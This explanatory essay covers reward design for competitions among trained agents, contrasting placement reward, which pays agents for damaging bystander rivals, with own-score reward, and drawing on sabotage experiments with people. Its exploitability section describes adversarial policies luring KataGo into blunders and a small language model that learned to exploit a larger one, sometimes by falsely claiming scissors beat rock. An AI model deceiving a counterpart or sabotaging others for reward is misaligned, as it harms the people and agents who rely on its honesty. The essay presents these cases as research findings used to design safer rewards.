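# Reward designs that keep competition but do not pay for harming bystander rivals

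## What placement reward pays for

A placement reward depends only on an agent's finishing place among all the competitors. First place earns the most, second place earns less, and so on. Sales contests and promotion ladders pay people this way, and researchers use the same scheme for artificial agents that compete in games with three or more players. An agent can climb a place by doing better, but it can also climb by making a rival do worse, even if that rival had no bearing on who would win. The design problem is to keep agents competing hard without rewarding that kind of harm.

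Many such agents are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into its next action. The designer assigns a numerical reward to what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over many attempts. The reward is the agent's only information about what the designer wanted. When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. For example, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained drones to race one another through the same narrow gates, where each drone's flight path constrains the others' (*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

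When two players compete only for rank, whatever hurts one helps the other. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) studies the general class of games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own rank, and points out that the connection to zero-sum games holds only for two players. With three or more players, A can hurt C without changing the contest for first place.

### Why designers pay by place

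One reason to reward placement is that rank can be easier to measure than output. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares piece rates, where pay rises with output, with tournaments, where workers win fixed prizes according to their rank, regardless of the margin. If workers are indifferent to risk, both schemes lead to the same investment in skill, so the choice between them can depend on the cost of measurement. A tournament requires only a judgement of who did better, while a piece rate requires a numerical measure of each worker's output. The paper gives the example of salesmen, whose output is easy to see and who typically earn piece rates, and executives, who compete for promotion.

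Absolute scores can also be hard to use with artificial agents. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, rejects absolute scores for single attempts as too unstable and instead ranks a group of attempts against one another. For contests between programs, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld writes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that the principled scheme would pay entrants in proportion to the points their programs earn. But this rewards people merely for entering, and an entry fee to offset it might bring the contest under gambling regulations.

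Ranking also removes the effect of luck that all agents share. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) models each agent's output as the sum of two parts, one that depends on its own effort and private luck, and a shock common to all. The common shock doesn't change the ranking, just as a headwind that costs every racer four seconds doesn't change their order. If the common shock varies enough, the best tournament beats the best individual contracts. If there is no common shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament, because ranking then only adds other agents' luck to each agent's pay. A designer who runs a simulated competition can often record the shared luck or give every agent the same starting conditions, which makes this reason for ranking much weaker.

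Placement reward can also keep pressure on an agent to improve, whereas an agent that has reached a fixed target has nothing more to gain from it. *Ranked Reward* (2018), a training method for combinatorial optimisation, avoids this problem by giving each new solution +1 or −1 depending on whether it beats a chosen percentile of the agent's own recent results, so the bar rises as the agent improves. In a many-player competition, the rivals raise the bar, provided that they are learning too.

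Prizes for every place, instead of first place alone, also put pressure on agents with no chance of winning. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2025) find that when the designer does not know how luck is distributed, the prize schedule that guarantees the most effort rewards every place except the last and has a distinct top prize. For quadratic effort costs, their upper bound on the worst-case loss of effort from rewarding only the winner is 35.5% with four agents and 98.9% with ten.

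These are good reasons, but the three economic models behind them all assume that an agent's output depends only on its own effort and luck, and that no agent can lower a rival's output. In practice people can do this, and *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) notes that tournaments may increase sabotage as well as effort. Agents in a game or a race can often sabotage rivals too.

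### One plus the number of rivals ahead

An agent's place is one plus the number of rivals ahead of it. If the prizes fall by the same step *b* from each place to the next, it follows that

reward = first prize − *b* × (number of rivals ahead).

Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies*, use this fact to split a ranking game with many players into two-player contests, one for every pair, in which the lower-ranked player loses *b*. Their aim was to compute equilibria quickly, but the split also shows that passing the player in second-last place is worth *b*, the same as passing the leader, whether or not it affects who wins.

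The round-robin version of *ArenaRL* uses the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, scoring each attempt by the share of the other attempts that it beats. This scoring is harmless there because the attempts are separate runs that cannot affect each other.

Unequal steps between prizes change the amounts but not the mechanism. Drugov and Ryvkin explain that a tournament rewards effort to the extent that the effort moves an agent past a competitor, and the reward is the gap between two adjacent prizes. An agent earns the same gap if it performs no better but drags the competitor's performance below its own.

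Points that an agent gains improve its position against every rival, while damage to one rival improves its position only against that rival. Harming a rival becomes the better move when that rival leads by more than the agent can gain but by less than it can destroy.

### Four players, one move left

In a four-player game, one move remains, and it belongs to A, the agent in training. B has 30 points, C has 24, A has 20 and D has 19. A can either gain 3 points or destroy 7 of one rival's points. The prizes for first through fourth place are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

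| A's move | Final scores | Winner | A's place | A's prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather 3 | B 30, C 24, A 23, D 19 | B | third | 1 |
| Take 7 from B | C 24, B 23, A 20, D 19 | C | third | 1 |
| Take 7 from C | B 30, A 20, D 19, C 17 | B | second | 2 |
| Take 7 from D | B 30, C 24, A 20, D 12 | B | third | 1 |

A cannot win whatever it does. It is 4 points behind C, so gaining 3 points would leave it in third place, while hitting C for 7 points would move it up to second. Placement reward therefore favors hitting C, even though A ends with 3 fewer points than it could have had. C falls from second to last, D rises from last to third without doing anything, and B wins either way.

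A threat is a rival who stands between the agent and the outcome the designer wants the competition to reward, usually the leader or a close pursuer. A bystander is a rival whose loss does not bring the agent closer to that outcome. If the aim is to win, B is the threat, although A can no longer do anything about it. C is a bystander, because B would still be ahead even if A could wipe out all 24 of C's points. These labels can change during the game. With ten moves left, A might still catch B, and C, who is 4 points ahead of A, would then also be a threat.

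The harm incentive measures how strongly a reward encourages an agent to damage a given rival. It is the most of its own score the agent would give up to lower that rival's score by a set amount. For example, suppose A starts from the 23 points it would have after gathering. A would give up almost 4 points to make C lose 7, because with C on 17, A comes second with any score above D's 19. It would give up nothing to make B or D lose 7, because neither loss would move A up a place if A gave up any points at all.

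In the Cooperative AI Foundation piece, Oesterheld gives a starker example. He imagines a tournament of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Now and then, a player can also reduce its opponent's score by 100 points without losing any itself and without the opponent ever finding out. A player rewarded for its own points has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

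He guesses that the problem is slight in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that people have mostly run, which offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself, and larger in complex games. He also expects the benefit of harming a random opponent to shrink as the field grows, since that opponent is unlikely to be a relevant rival. This is less reassuring when agents can read the scoreboard, because A does not pick its target at random, and a bigger field, if anything, makes it more likely that someone is a few points ahead.

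### Harm that pays and harm that merely happens

Much of the damage competitors do to each other is unrelated to how the designer rewards placement. Geles and colleagues trained some of their drone policies alone, purely for speed, with no observation of opponents. When four copies of such a policy raced each other in simulation, they collided at the first gate with a probability of 85%, because all of them took the same line. The collisions were a by-product of flying fast, since training had never rewarded these policies for a rival's crash.

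*Agent Incentives* (2021) formally distinguishes the cases using the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a quantity when controlling the quantity is a means of getting reward, so that part of the reward for an action comes through the action's effect on the quantity. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) states that an agent has no such incentive on a quantity that does not influence the reward.

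In a competition, we can test whether an action's extra reward comes from harming a rival by restoring the rival's score, keeping everything else about the action the same, and checking whether the action still earns more than the alternative. If C gets back the 7 points it lost from the hit, A is third with 20 points and receives the same prize it would have received for gathering, so all of A's extra prize came from C's loss. By contrast, a drone rewarded only for its own speed would earn no less if a crashed rival were put back in the air.

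The two kinds of harm need different repairs. When an agent harms rivals because doing so raises its reward, a designer can remove the harm by making the reward independent of rivals' scores. By-product harm remains after that change, and reducing it may take a penalty or practice among other agents. Geles and colleagues used practice, training drone policies against a varied league of opponents. These policies crashed in 23.30% of cases, averaged over fields of up to eight drones, compared with 77.99% for policies trained alone.

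Training with placement reward also makes accidental and deliberate harm harder to tell apart. If a careless move happens to knock a rival down a place, the agent gets a larger reward, and the algorithm will tend to reinforce the move regardless of why the agent first made it.

A reward that depends on rivals' scores can also benefit a bystander. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) built *Suphx*, a program for four-player mahjong. A game has several rounds (8 to 12 on the platform they used), and the rank of the accumulated scores sets the final reward. They note that a player with a big lead near the end may purposely let the third- or fourth-placed player win a round to keep first place safe. A reward based on each round's score would treat that as a failure, so they trained a second network to predict the final, rank-based reward and rewarded the program for the change in that prediction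 from one round to the next. Like A when it attacks C, the leader is changing a rival's score for the sake of its own place.

### The designer's first decision

Whether A's hit on C is a fault depends on what the designer wants from the competition. If the aim is winning, C and D are bystanders and the hit is wasted. If the aim is for each player to score highly, every rival is a bystander and A should have gathered instead. If the aim is a full ordering, second place is worth having in itself, C is A's rival for it, and the hit is ordinary competition. Even then, a designer who wants the ordering to show who gathers best might object, because the hit put A above a player who had gathered more.

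Which rivals matter to a player depends on the player's aim. Brandt and colleagues describe single-loser games, such as a round of musical chairs, in which players care only about not coming last. In such a game, a player in A's position would have to watch D, one point behind, and could ignore C.

Which agent looks best depends on how placements are scored. In 64,000 simulated four-player races, Geles and colleagues found that policies trained alone for speed took the largest share of first places but failed to finish most of their races. League-trained policies finished far more consistently. The fast but fragile policies may be the better choice if only first place counts, they suggest, while any scoring that values consistent finishing favours the league-trained ones. *ColosseumRL* (2019), a framework for many-player games, had similarly observed that the agent with the most wins is not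 always the one that seems intuitively best, so it reports how often each agent finished in each position.

A designer can also combine aims, but this makes the reward harder to interpret. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes agents whose reward balances total race time against a bonus for winning. Two agents with similar rewards may differ in performance, because a slower agent can win from a favourable start and a faster one can lose from a bad start. The paper therefore compares its agents using Elo ratings, as in chess, which depend on whom an agent has beaten.

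Placement reward with equal steps matches only one of the three aims, the full ordering. A designer who wants a winner or a high score but rewards placement will also reward some moves like A's hit on C.

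## How to measure strength, exploitability and harm

To choose between two rewards, a designer can train an agent with each and compare the agents on three measures. Competitive strength is how well an agent places or scores against capable opponents it did not train with. Exploitability is how much worse the agent does once opponents have trained against it. Harm is how much rivals lose because of the agent's actions. The designer should choose all three tests before training starts, since almost any agent looks good against some set of opponents.

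### Strength

To test strength, the designer plays each candidate agent against many random draws from a reserved pool of opponents that none of the candidates has met, rotating the starting positions. The results should report place and own score separately because the action that improves one may not improve the other. In the four-player example, hitting C gave A a better place than gathering would have, but gathering would have given it a better score.

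The opponents have to be new because many agents train by self-play (against copies of themselves) and can pick up habits that only work with those copies. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, note that an agent can do dramatically worse against agents from another run of the same training program, even if only the random seed differs. The easiest pool to build therefore consists of agents trained with other seeds. A better pool also includes agents trained with other rewards and some hand-written agents.

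Melting Pot is a well-known test suite that tests agents with players they did not meet in training (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). Agents may train in a game's physical world as much as they like, but they meet the "background population" of other players only in the test. In visitor mode the agents under test are a minority among these strangers, and in resident mode they are the majority. The paper gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small share of the traffic or most of it. Someone choosing a reward for a competition has the same problem, because an agent that does well as the only aggressive player may do badly when everyone has trained with the same reward.

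Held-out opponents do not stop people from tuning agents to the test. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 unseen scenarios. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. The winning entry was a set of hand-written policies, one for each of the four game worlds, with code to distinguish its own side from the background players. The top two teams excelled in a few worlds and did very badly in others. The organisers suspect that the unseen scenarios were too similar to the practice ones, and say that ranking the teams world by world would have been better.

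Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest in *Beyond the high score*, using labels for the cooperative skills each scenario called for. High-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that called for none of these skills, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocating and following conventions. The skill profiles are rough because the labels were sparse. But a different mix of scenarios could well have produced a different winner, which is a reason to report strength against each type of opponent as well as the average.

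Researchers still use Melting Pot. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), for example, used three of its worlds to test whether a method for giving game characters distinct personas carries over to new games. For language models, the contest's organisers moved to Concordia, a simulator in which agents interact in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps the resident and visitor modes. It found significant gaps between the abilities of agents in a 2024 contest and the robust generalisation needed for reliable cooperation.

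### Exploitability

To measure exploitability, the designer stops the agent's learning, trains opponents to lower its result, and reports how far the result drops. The figures below are invented for an agent in four-player races.

| Opponents of the frozen agent | Mean place |
|---|---|
| Held-out pool | 1.8 |
| Same pool after extra training against other agents | 2.1 |
| Trained against this agent, first attempt | 2.4 |
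| Trained against this agent, second attempt | 2.6 |

The drop is 0.8 of a place, from 1.8 to 2.6. The designer should use the more damaging attempt instead of averaging the two, because the aim is to find how badly the agent can do. The second row is a control, because opponents who trained for longer may simply race better. In this example, that accounts for 0.3 of the drop, leaving 0.5 for weaknesses particular to this agent.

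Even 0.8 is only a lower bound. True exploitability is the loss to the most damaging opponents possible, and finding them exactly requires searching the whole game, which is infeasible for large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an opponent instead, and its opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-style agent, which combines self-play with search. A trained opponent may still miss weaknesses that a better one would find. To tighten the bound, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents by different methods, each from a different starting point, and keeps the most successful.

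The board game Go shows how far off the bound can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won over 97% of their games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. These opponents, known as adversarial policies, won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the defended program never lost to the old attacker, so a test with that attacker alone would have put its exploitability at zero. When they trained the attacker further, it won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

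A drop in an agent's score against an attacker is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker trained, so every candidate agent should face attackers with the same training budget. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for the bluffing game liar's poker. Attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones, and these results are comparable because the test was the same each time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods for two-player games and finds that policies trained alone were easier to exploit than almost all those trained against opponents. With enough training, though, the attacker won more than half its games against every policy.

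Language models are open to the same attack. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a small model against a frozen, much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The two models exchanged messages and then divided coins, which were worth more to whoever held the better rock-paper-scissors hand. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result. The team also trained agents to return cooperation and punish greed, and opponents trained against them learned to cooperate.

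*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports a less demanding test of newer models in matching pennies, a two-player game in which a predictable player loses. The test uses half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's move and the other half to score that move, so the opponent gets no credit for chance patterns. The opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff ranged from 15.9% against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.2% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models had access to a randomizer, the largest gain was 13.7%.

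### Why a third player removes the guarantee

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who changes strategy cannot push a player who keeps the equilibrium strategy below its equilibrium result.

In a three-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy may not protect a player whose two opponents both change their strategies. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game they call Offense-Defense. One player either relaxes or defends, and the other two each choose whether to attack that player or each other. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. An attacker who switches alone gains nothing, because it takes an amount *β* from the relaxed player but loses *β* to the other attacker. If both switch, the relaxed player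 loses 2*β*, even though it has kept to its equilibrium strategy.

MacQueen and Wright call this loss the agent's vulnerability:

vulnerability = expected result with the original opponents − result against the worst opponents in a chosen set.

This is close to exploitability as defined here. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the more common formula, which averages how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's gain equals the agent's loss. But in a four-player game the opponent may gain because a different player loses, so a designer who cares about the agent should measure how much the agent itself loses.

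MacQueen and Wright prove a bound on vulnerability for games that nearly split into two-player zero-sum contests, but only if equilibrium play in the whole game is also close to equilibrium in every pair. Offense-Defense splits perfectly into pairs but fails the second condition. Placement reward with equal steps also splits into pairs when agents cannot affect each other's scores, but splitting alone does not limit vulnerability. If agents can hit each other, the reward no longer splits into pairs, because B's hit on C can decide whether A finishes ahead of C.

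More players also make it harder to choose the attackers' objective. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an attacker trained only to lower its partner's reward learned to collect no coins, and every agent tested scored zero, so the test could not help choose between them. In a four-player race, three opponents trained only to hold one agent back could probably make any driver fail. The test is therefore worth repeating with a single attacker in an ordinary field, and again with opponents trained to improve their own results in races that always include the frozen agent.

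Defences also tend to assume two players. PATROL, an existing defence, relies on a zero-sum contest between one attacker and one victim, according to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks in systems with many parties. When the researchers retrained the victims against three fixed attackers on one map, training did not converge and the victims' ordinary performance suffered.

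### Harm

The natural unit for harm is points, because scores show whether a rival lost anything. Finishing places don't show this, since they always add up to ten in a field of four. An agent that moves up a place pushes another down, whether it gathered more or wrecked a rival.

A replacement test runs the same games twice, once with the agent and once with a reference policy in its seat, and compares the rivals' scores. If the reference is an agent that gathers, A's hit lowers C's score by 7 points and leaves B's and D's unchanged. Leibo and colleagues suggested a similar measure for Melting Pot, the average return of the background players, along with how unequally any loss falls on them. The contest did not use the background players' returns to rank teams. Trivedi and colleagues later found that the background players had often done badly in games with the high-scoring teams. In one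 video, two agents from the same entry kill the only outsider and then share its territory.

Measured harm depends heavily on the reference policy. Any competent agent would look harmful beside a policy that does nothing, because the idle policy leaves more for everyone. An own-score agent of about the same strength is a fairer reference. Even then, the test measures an effect without assigning blame. For example, a count of contacts between cars treats both drivers alike, even if only one swerved. Weak agents also do damage by accident, so it helps to plot harm against strength and compare agents of similar ability, much as researchers in car racing plotted team score against questionable collisions.

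A small study of people suggests that scores can also fail to show a change in what competitors are trying to do. In *The Influence of Reward on the Social Valence of Interactions*, Alves, Dias and colleagues (2020) had 33 pairs play a word game in which each player needed four letters, two of which the other player also needed. Each player had four actions per level and could use each one to take a letter or give it away. Every pair played seven levels under each of two scoring systems, in random order and without being told the rules. The Competition version gave a player 5 points for taking a useful letter and deducted 5 from the other player if they needed it too. Taking a letter that only the other player needed earned nothing but still deducted 5 from that player. The Mutual Help version rewarded keeping the two players' progress equal.

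After each version, the players rated what they had tried to do to the other person, from −3 (complicate) to 3 (help). The mean was −1.5 under Competition and 0.74 under Mutual Help, a large difference (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, Z ≈ 6.60, p < .001, r ≈ .812). They also took more letters under Competition, about 3.60 per level against 2.99. But the final gap between the two players' scores hardly differed, averaging 20 points under Competition and 18.5 under Mutual Help (p ≈ 0.27), so measuring only that gap would have missed these differences.

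The reported effect size matches a test that treats the 66 people as independent, but the two players in each pair affected each other's games, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The ratings are self-reports from people sitting side by side. Each game had only two players, so there were no bystanders, and neither version rewarded rank itself. The study supports the general claim that scoring can change whether people try to hinder each other, but not any particular claim about placement reward.

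For artificial agents, the designer can measure the motive more directly by testing how many points an agent will give up to harm a rival. The designer adds an action that takes, say, 7 points from a chosen rival and some points from the agent itself, then raises the agent's loss until it stops using the action. The loss at which it stops estimates the harm incentive. The designer should record this estimate separately for the leader, for neighbours in rank and for trailing rivals, because sacrificing points to stop a leader may be good competition, but sacrificing them to hurt someone far behind rarely is.

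The number of points an agent will give up to harm a rival depends on the other players' scores. In the four-player example, A could have 23 points but would give up almost 4 of them to hit C. If D had 22 points instead of 19, A would give up less than 1, because losing any more would drop it behind D. The test therefore has to cover many score gaps. We learn little from cases where the harming action loses the agent no points, since an own-score agent has no reason either to use such an action or to avoid it.

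The agent also has to understand the action it is offered and the penalty for taking it. It will use an unfamiliar action more or less at random, so a copy of the agent needs to practise with the action under varying, visible penalties. The practice should use a copy because it may itself teach the copy to do harm. A dummy action with the same penalty and no effect shows how often the agent incurs the penalty by mistake.

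A carry-over test puts the agent in a setting where rank earns no reward and harming a rival slightly lowers the agent's own reward, and compares it with an agent that never trained for rank. Any extra harm suggests a habit left over from training. Some of the opponents should never attack, because an agent that hits back at an aggressive rival may only be protecting its own score. If the agent is a language model, the designer can state the new reward rule in its instructions. If the policy can't read the rule, the test can't show whether it would stop harming rivals once informed of the change, but the harm is still a warning against using the policy elsewhere. The designer can then resume training with an own-score reward and measure how long the harm takes to disappear.

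## Rewarding each agent's own score

An own-score reward depends only on what the agent itself achieves, not on how its rivals do. The score might be points gathered, money earned or, in drone racing, progress along the course. In the four-player example, A has 20 points and one move left. It can gather 3 points or destroy 7 of a rival's. Gathering leaves A with 23 points and destroying a rival's points leaves it with 20, so under an own-score reward A gathers.

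A's harm incentive is now zero for every rival, because no loss to B, C or D increases A's reward. It stays at zero whatever the scores are, whereas under placement reward it changes with the gaps between scores.

### When harm still pays

A's last move is an easy case, since nothing that happens to C afterwards can affect A. Suppose instead that A and C each have five moves left, A moves first, and the only points within reach are 12 in a patch they share. Each can take 3 per move. If both gather, the patch is empty after two moves each, and A has gained 6. If A uses its first move to knock C out of the game, it can empty the patch alone in its other four moves and gain 12. An own-score agent that learns to plan this far ahead will attack C.

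A gains from this attack because C is absent, not because C's score is low. We can test for this motive by putting C back in the patch and checking whether the attack still earns A more than gathering. Giving C back any points it lost would not reveal the motive. In the Melting Pot contest, the two agents that killed the only outsider and then shared its territory may have gained in the same way.

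Scoring rules can also reward harm more directly. If A's hit transferred C's 7 points to A instead of destroying them, A would finish with 27 points by hitting and 23 by gathering. In poker, every chip a player wins comes from another player, so rewarding players for their own chips also rewards them for their opponents' losses.

Own-score reward removes the reward for a rival's low score, but the rules of the game still determine whether hurting a rival is a good way to earn points. The designer can often change those rules. If C missed only one move after the attack, A would get 6 points from the patch whether or not it attacked. If each player had a separate patch, A would have no reason to attack.

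### Subtracting the rivals' average

A designer who wants agents to care how they compare with the field can subtract the mean of the rivals' scores from the agent's own:

reward = own score − (sum of rivals' scores) ÷ (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of players. Each point the agent gains adds 1 to its reward. Each point it destroys adds only 1/(*N* − 1), because the loss falls on one rival out of *N* − 1. Harming a single rival therefore pays only if the damage is more than *N* − 1 times the gain the agent gives up. With four players, A would have to destroy more than 9 points to justify giving up 3, and it can destroy only 7.

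| A's move | Placement prize | Own score | Own score minus rivals' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather 3 | 1 | 23 | −1.33 |
| Take 7 from C | 2 | 20 | −2.00 |
| Take 7 from B or D | 1 | 20 | −2.00 |

If C were A's only opponent, gathering would give A −1 and hitting would give it +3, so the hit would pay.

Subtracting the mean weakens the harm incentive without removing it. A would give up to 7/3 points (about 2.3) to make a rival lose 7. This amount is the same whether the rival is the leader, a close neighbour or in last place, so the reward doesn't distinguish threats from bystanders. With 20 players, the amount falls to about 0.4 points.

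Adding players protects bystanders only if each attack hits one rival. An action that takes 4 points from every rival lowers their mean by 4 however many there are, so it earns more reward than gathering 3 points. Subtracting the rivals' mean also discourages agents from helping each other. Suppose A could make a trade that earned A 2 points and C 9. An agent rewarded for its own score would accept. Under the subtraction, the trade would lower A's reward by 1, because C's gain raises the mean by 3. The players' rewards always sum to zero, so no deal can raise everyone's reward.

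Designers can end up with this reward by accident. Training programs commonly subtract an average from rewards to make learning steadier. If a program subtracts the average score of all the players in the same match, the result is (*N* − 1)/*N* times the reward above, and agents again gain by lowering rivals' scores. Subtracting an average from other matches avoids the problem, because the agent's actions cannot affect that average.

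### Sabotage when pay depends on rank

Employers face a similar choice between piece rates and tournaments, and in a tournament they must also decide how far apart to set the prizes. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that when rewards depend on comparisons between workers, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behaviour that hurts the firm, and that some narrowing is efficient.

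Equal pay is the limiting case. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) analyses teams whose members sabotage each other to get the owner to adopt a pay scheme they prefer. Committing to pay everyone the same removes this reason for sabotage.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) tested the effect of prize gaps on 336 students. Each group had one principal and three agents and stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, the principal set the pay. In all but one control version, each agent then chose a level of effort, which raised its own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the other two agents' output. Luck added or removed up to 60 units of output. The agent with the most output won the higher prize, and the other two received the lower one.

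The experiment has an exact prediction for agents who care only about money. Because luck spans 120 units, one more unit of either effort or sabotage raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/120 when all three behave alike. If the gap between the prizes is Δ, that unit is worth Δ/120. Effort *e* costs the agent *e*²/70 and sabotage *s* costs *s*²/20, so the next unit of each costs about *e*/35 and *s*/10. Setting these equal to Δ/120 gives

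*e* = 7Δ/24 and *s* = Δ/12.

Both should rise in proportion to the prize gap, and both should be zero under flat pay.

Each extra unit of prize gap raised effort by 0.110 and sabotage by 0.041, less than the predicted 0.292 and 0.083. Each agent faced sabotage from two others, so the extra sabotage cancelled about three quarters of the extra effort.

Some sabotage remained under flat pay. With neutral instructions, which asked agents to choose two numbers, sabotage averaged 5.7 under flat pay and 11.0 under tournament pay. When the instructions called the harmful choice "sabotage", the average under flat pay fell to 2.3. The average under tournament pay fell to 9.9, which was not a statistically significant change. Letting the whole group exchange messages cut average sabotage from 9.5 to 4.4, and principals in these groups chose a high flat wage almost half the time. Because principals chose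 the pay, groups with flat wages may have differed from the others in ways that also affected sabotage.

Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, randomly assigned pay schemes in a real workplace. They hired 81 people to work one shift each, phoning potential donors to a charity. Some earned $12 an hour. Others earned $8 an hour, plus another $8 an hour if they raised more in pledges than a paired co-worker who would use their call list next. Calls to past donors produced a pledge 7.1% of the time and calls to strangers 0.6%. A caller could therefore hurt the co-worker by skipping a stranger and falsely recording that nobody was home, which left the number on the list for the co-worker to try. The researchers used phone records to identify the callers who did this.

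Five of the 16 callers on hourly pay (31%) committed sabotage at least once, compared with ten of the 16 whose pay depended on rank (63%, p = 0.077). With so few callers, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Callers could have done much more damage by crossing off past donors they had not reached, but they hardly ever did. Among 32 callers who received a surprise rise in base pay on top of the tournament, the sabotage rate was lower, at about 47%, though this drop could easily be chance (p = 0.307). When the researchers let 17 other callers choose between hourly and tournament pay, 16 chose hourly.

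A more recent field experiment varied the prize gap while holding total pay fixed. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, recruited 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India, who packed tomatoes for three minutes at a time in groups of three. In the main versions, each group shared 1,400 rupees, and the split ranged from 600 for the winner and 400 for each of the others to 1,000 for the winner and 200 for each of the others.

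In some versions, an expert scored each basket by multiplying the number of tomatoes by a quality rating. In others, group members scored one another's baskets while the expert secretly scored the same ones, and Dugar and Kamei measured sabotage as the difference between the two scores. The results below are for workers who tried both the smallest and the largest gap, 90 under each kind of scoring.

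| | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's score when the expert decided the winner | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Expert's score when peers decided the winner | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Shortfall in peers' scores | 5.9 | 23.5 |

Widening the gap improved performance considerably when the expert decided the winner, but not significantly when peers did. Under peer scoring, workers packed more tomatoes for the larger prize, but the quality of their packing fell. The workers then chose which scheme to use for a final round. All 90 chose the largest gap under expert scoring, while 91.1% chose the smallest under peer scoring. Dugar and Kamei ran the two kinds of scoring in different months and villages, so the difference between expert and peer scoring is less certain than the effect of the gap, which they measured among the same workers.

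Another proposal keeps a prize for the winner but makes it grow with everyone's output, so that damage to a rival shrinks the prize. Güth, Levínský and colleagues (2016), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates Revisited*, compared such prizes with fixed prizes and piece rates in an experiment with 112 people. Six agents worked for each principal and competed in pairs. The principals chose among 15 pay schemes that should, in theory, all have produced the same effort. The scheme that paid only an output-dependent prize was the most popular and the most profitable, with an average profit of 910 per pair. A fixed prize alone made 656, though only one principal tried it, for ten rounds. No principal chose a pure piece rate, which in theory would have left no profit. However, agents worked harder when piece rates made up more of their pay.

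Güth and colleagues argue that output-dependent prizes should also reduce sabotage, but their participants had no way to sabotage anyone. The four-player example suggests that the protection can be weak. Suppose the prizes for first, second and third place are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of the total points. If A gathers, it comes third and receives a sixth of 96, or 16. If A hits C, it comes second and receives a third of 86, or about 28.7. Hitting D would now earn A only 14.3, less than gathering, so these prizes discourage damage that doesn't change A's place, but A still gains by hitting C.

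### From people to trained agents

None of these four experiments compares sabotage under a piece rate with sabotage under a tournament. Harbring and Irlenbusch, like Flory and colleagues, compared tournaments with flat pay, which doesn't depend on output. Dugar and Kamei compared different tournaments, and Güth and colleagues included piece rates but no sabotage. There is fairly good evidence that wider prize gaps lead to more sabotage, but the case for own-score reward rests mainly on the simpler point that it doesn't reward an agent for a rival's loss.

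The human results could also be misleading because people differ from trained agents. Some of the students sabotaged others even when it cost them money and gained them nothing. (The callers on hourly pay are harder to interpret, since falsely recording that nobody was home also saved them a tedious call.) But people also passed up sabotage that would have earned them money. An agent that starts from random behaviour and learns only from reward has no human spite or scruples, so the difference between own-score and placement reward could be larger for such agents than for people. Language models may be closer to people, because they learn from human writing. Calling the harmful choice "sabotage" had an effect, which is a reason to test language models with more than one wording of the same game.

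Narrowing the prize gaps doesn't transfer directly to artificial agents either. People weigh a prize against the effort and discomfort of winning it, so a smaller prize can make sabotage no longer worthwhile. If an artificial agent's whole reward is its prize, halving every prize doesn't change which move is best. A would receive 1 for hitting C and 0.5 for gathering, instead of 2 and 1, and would still hit C.

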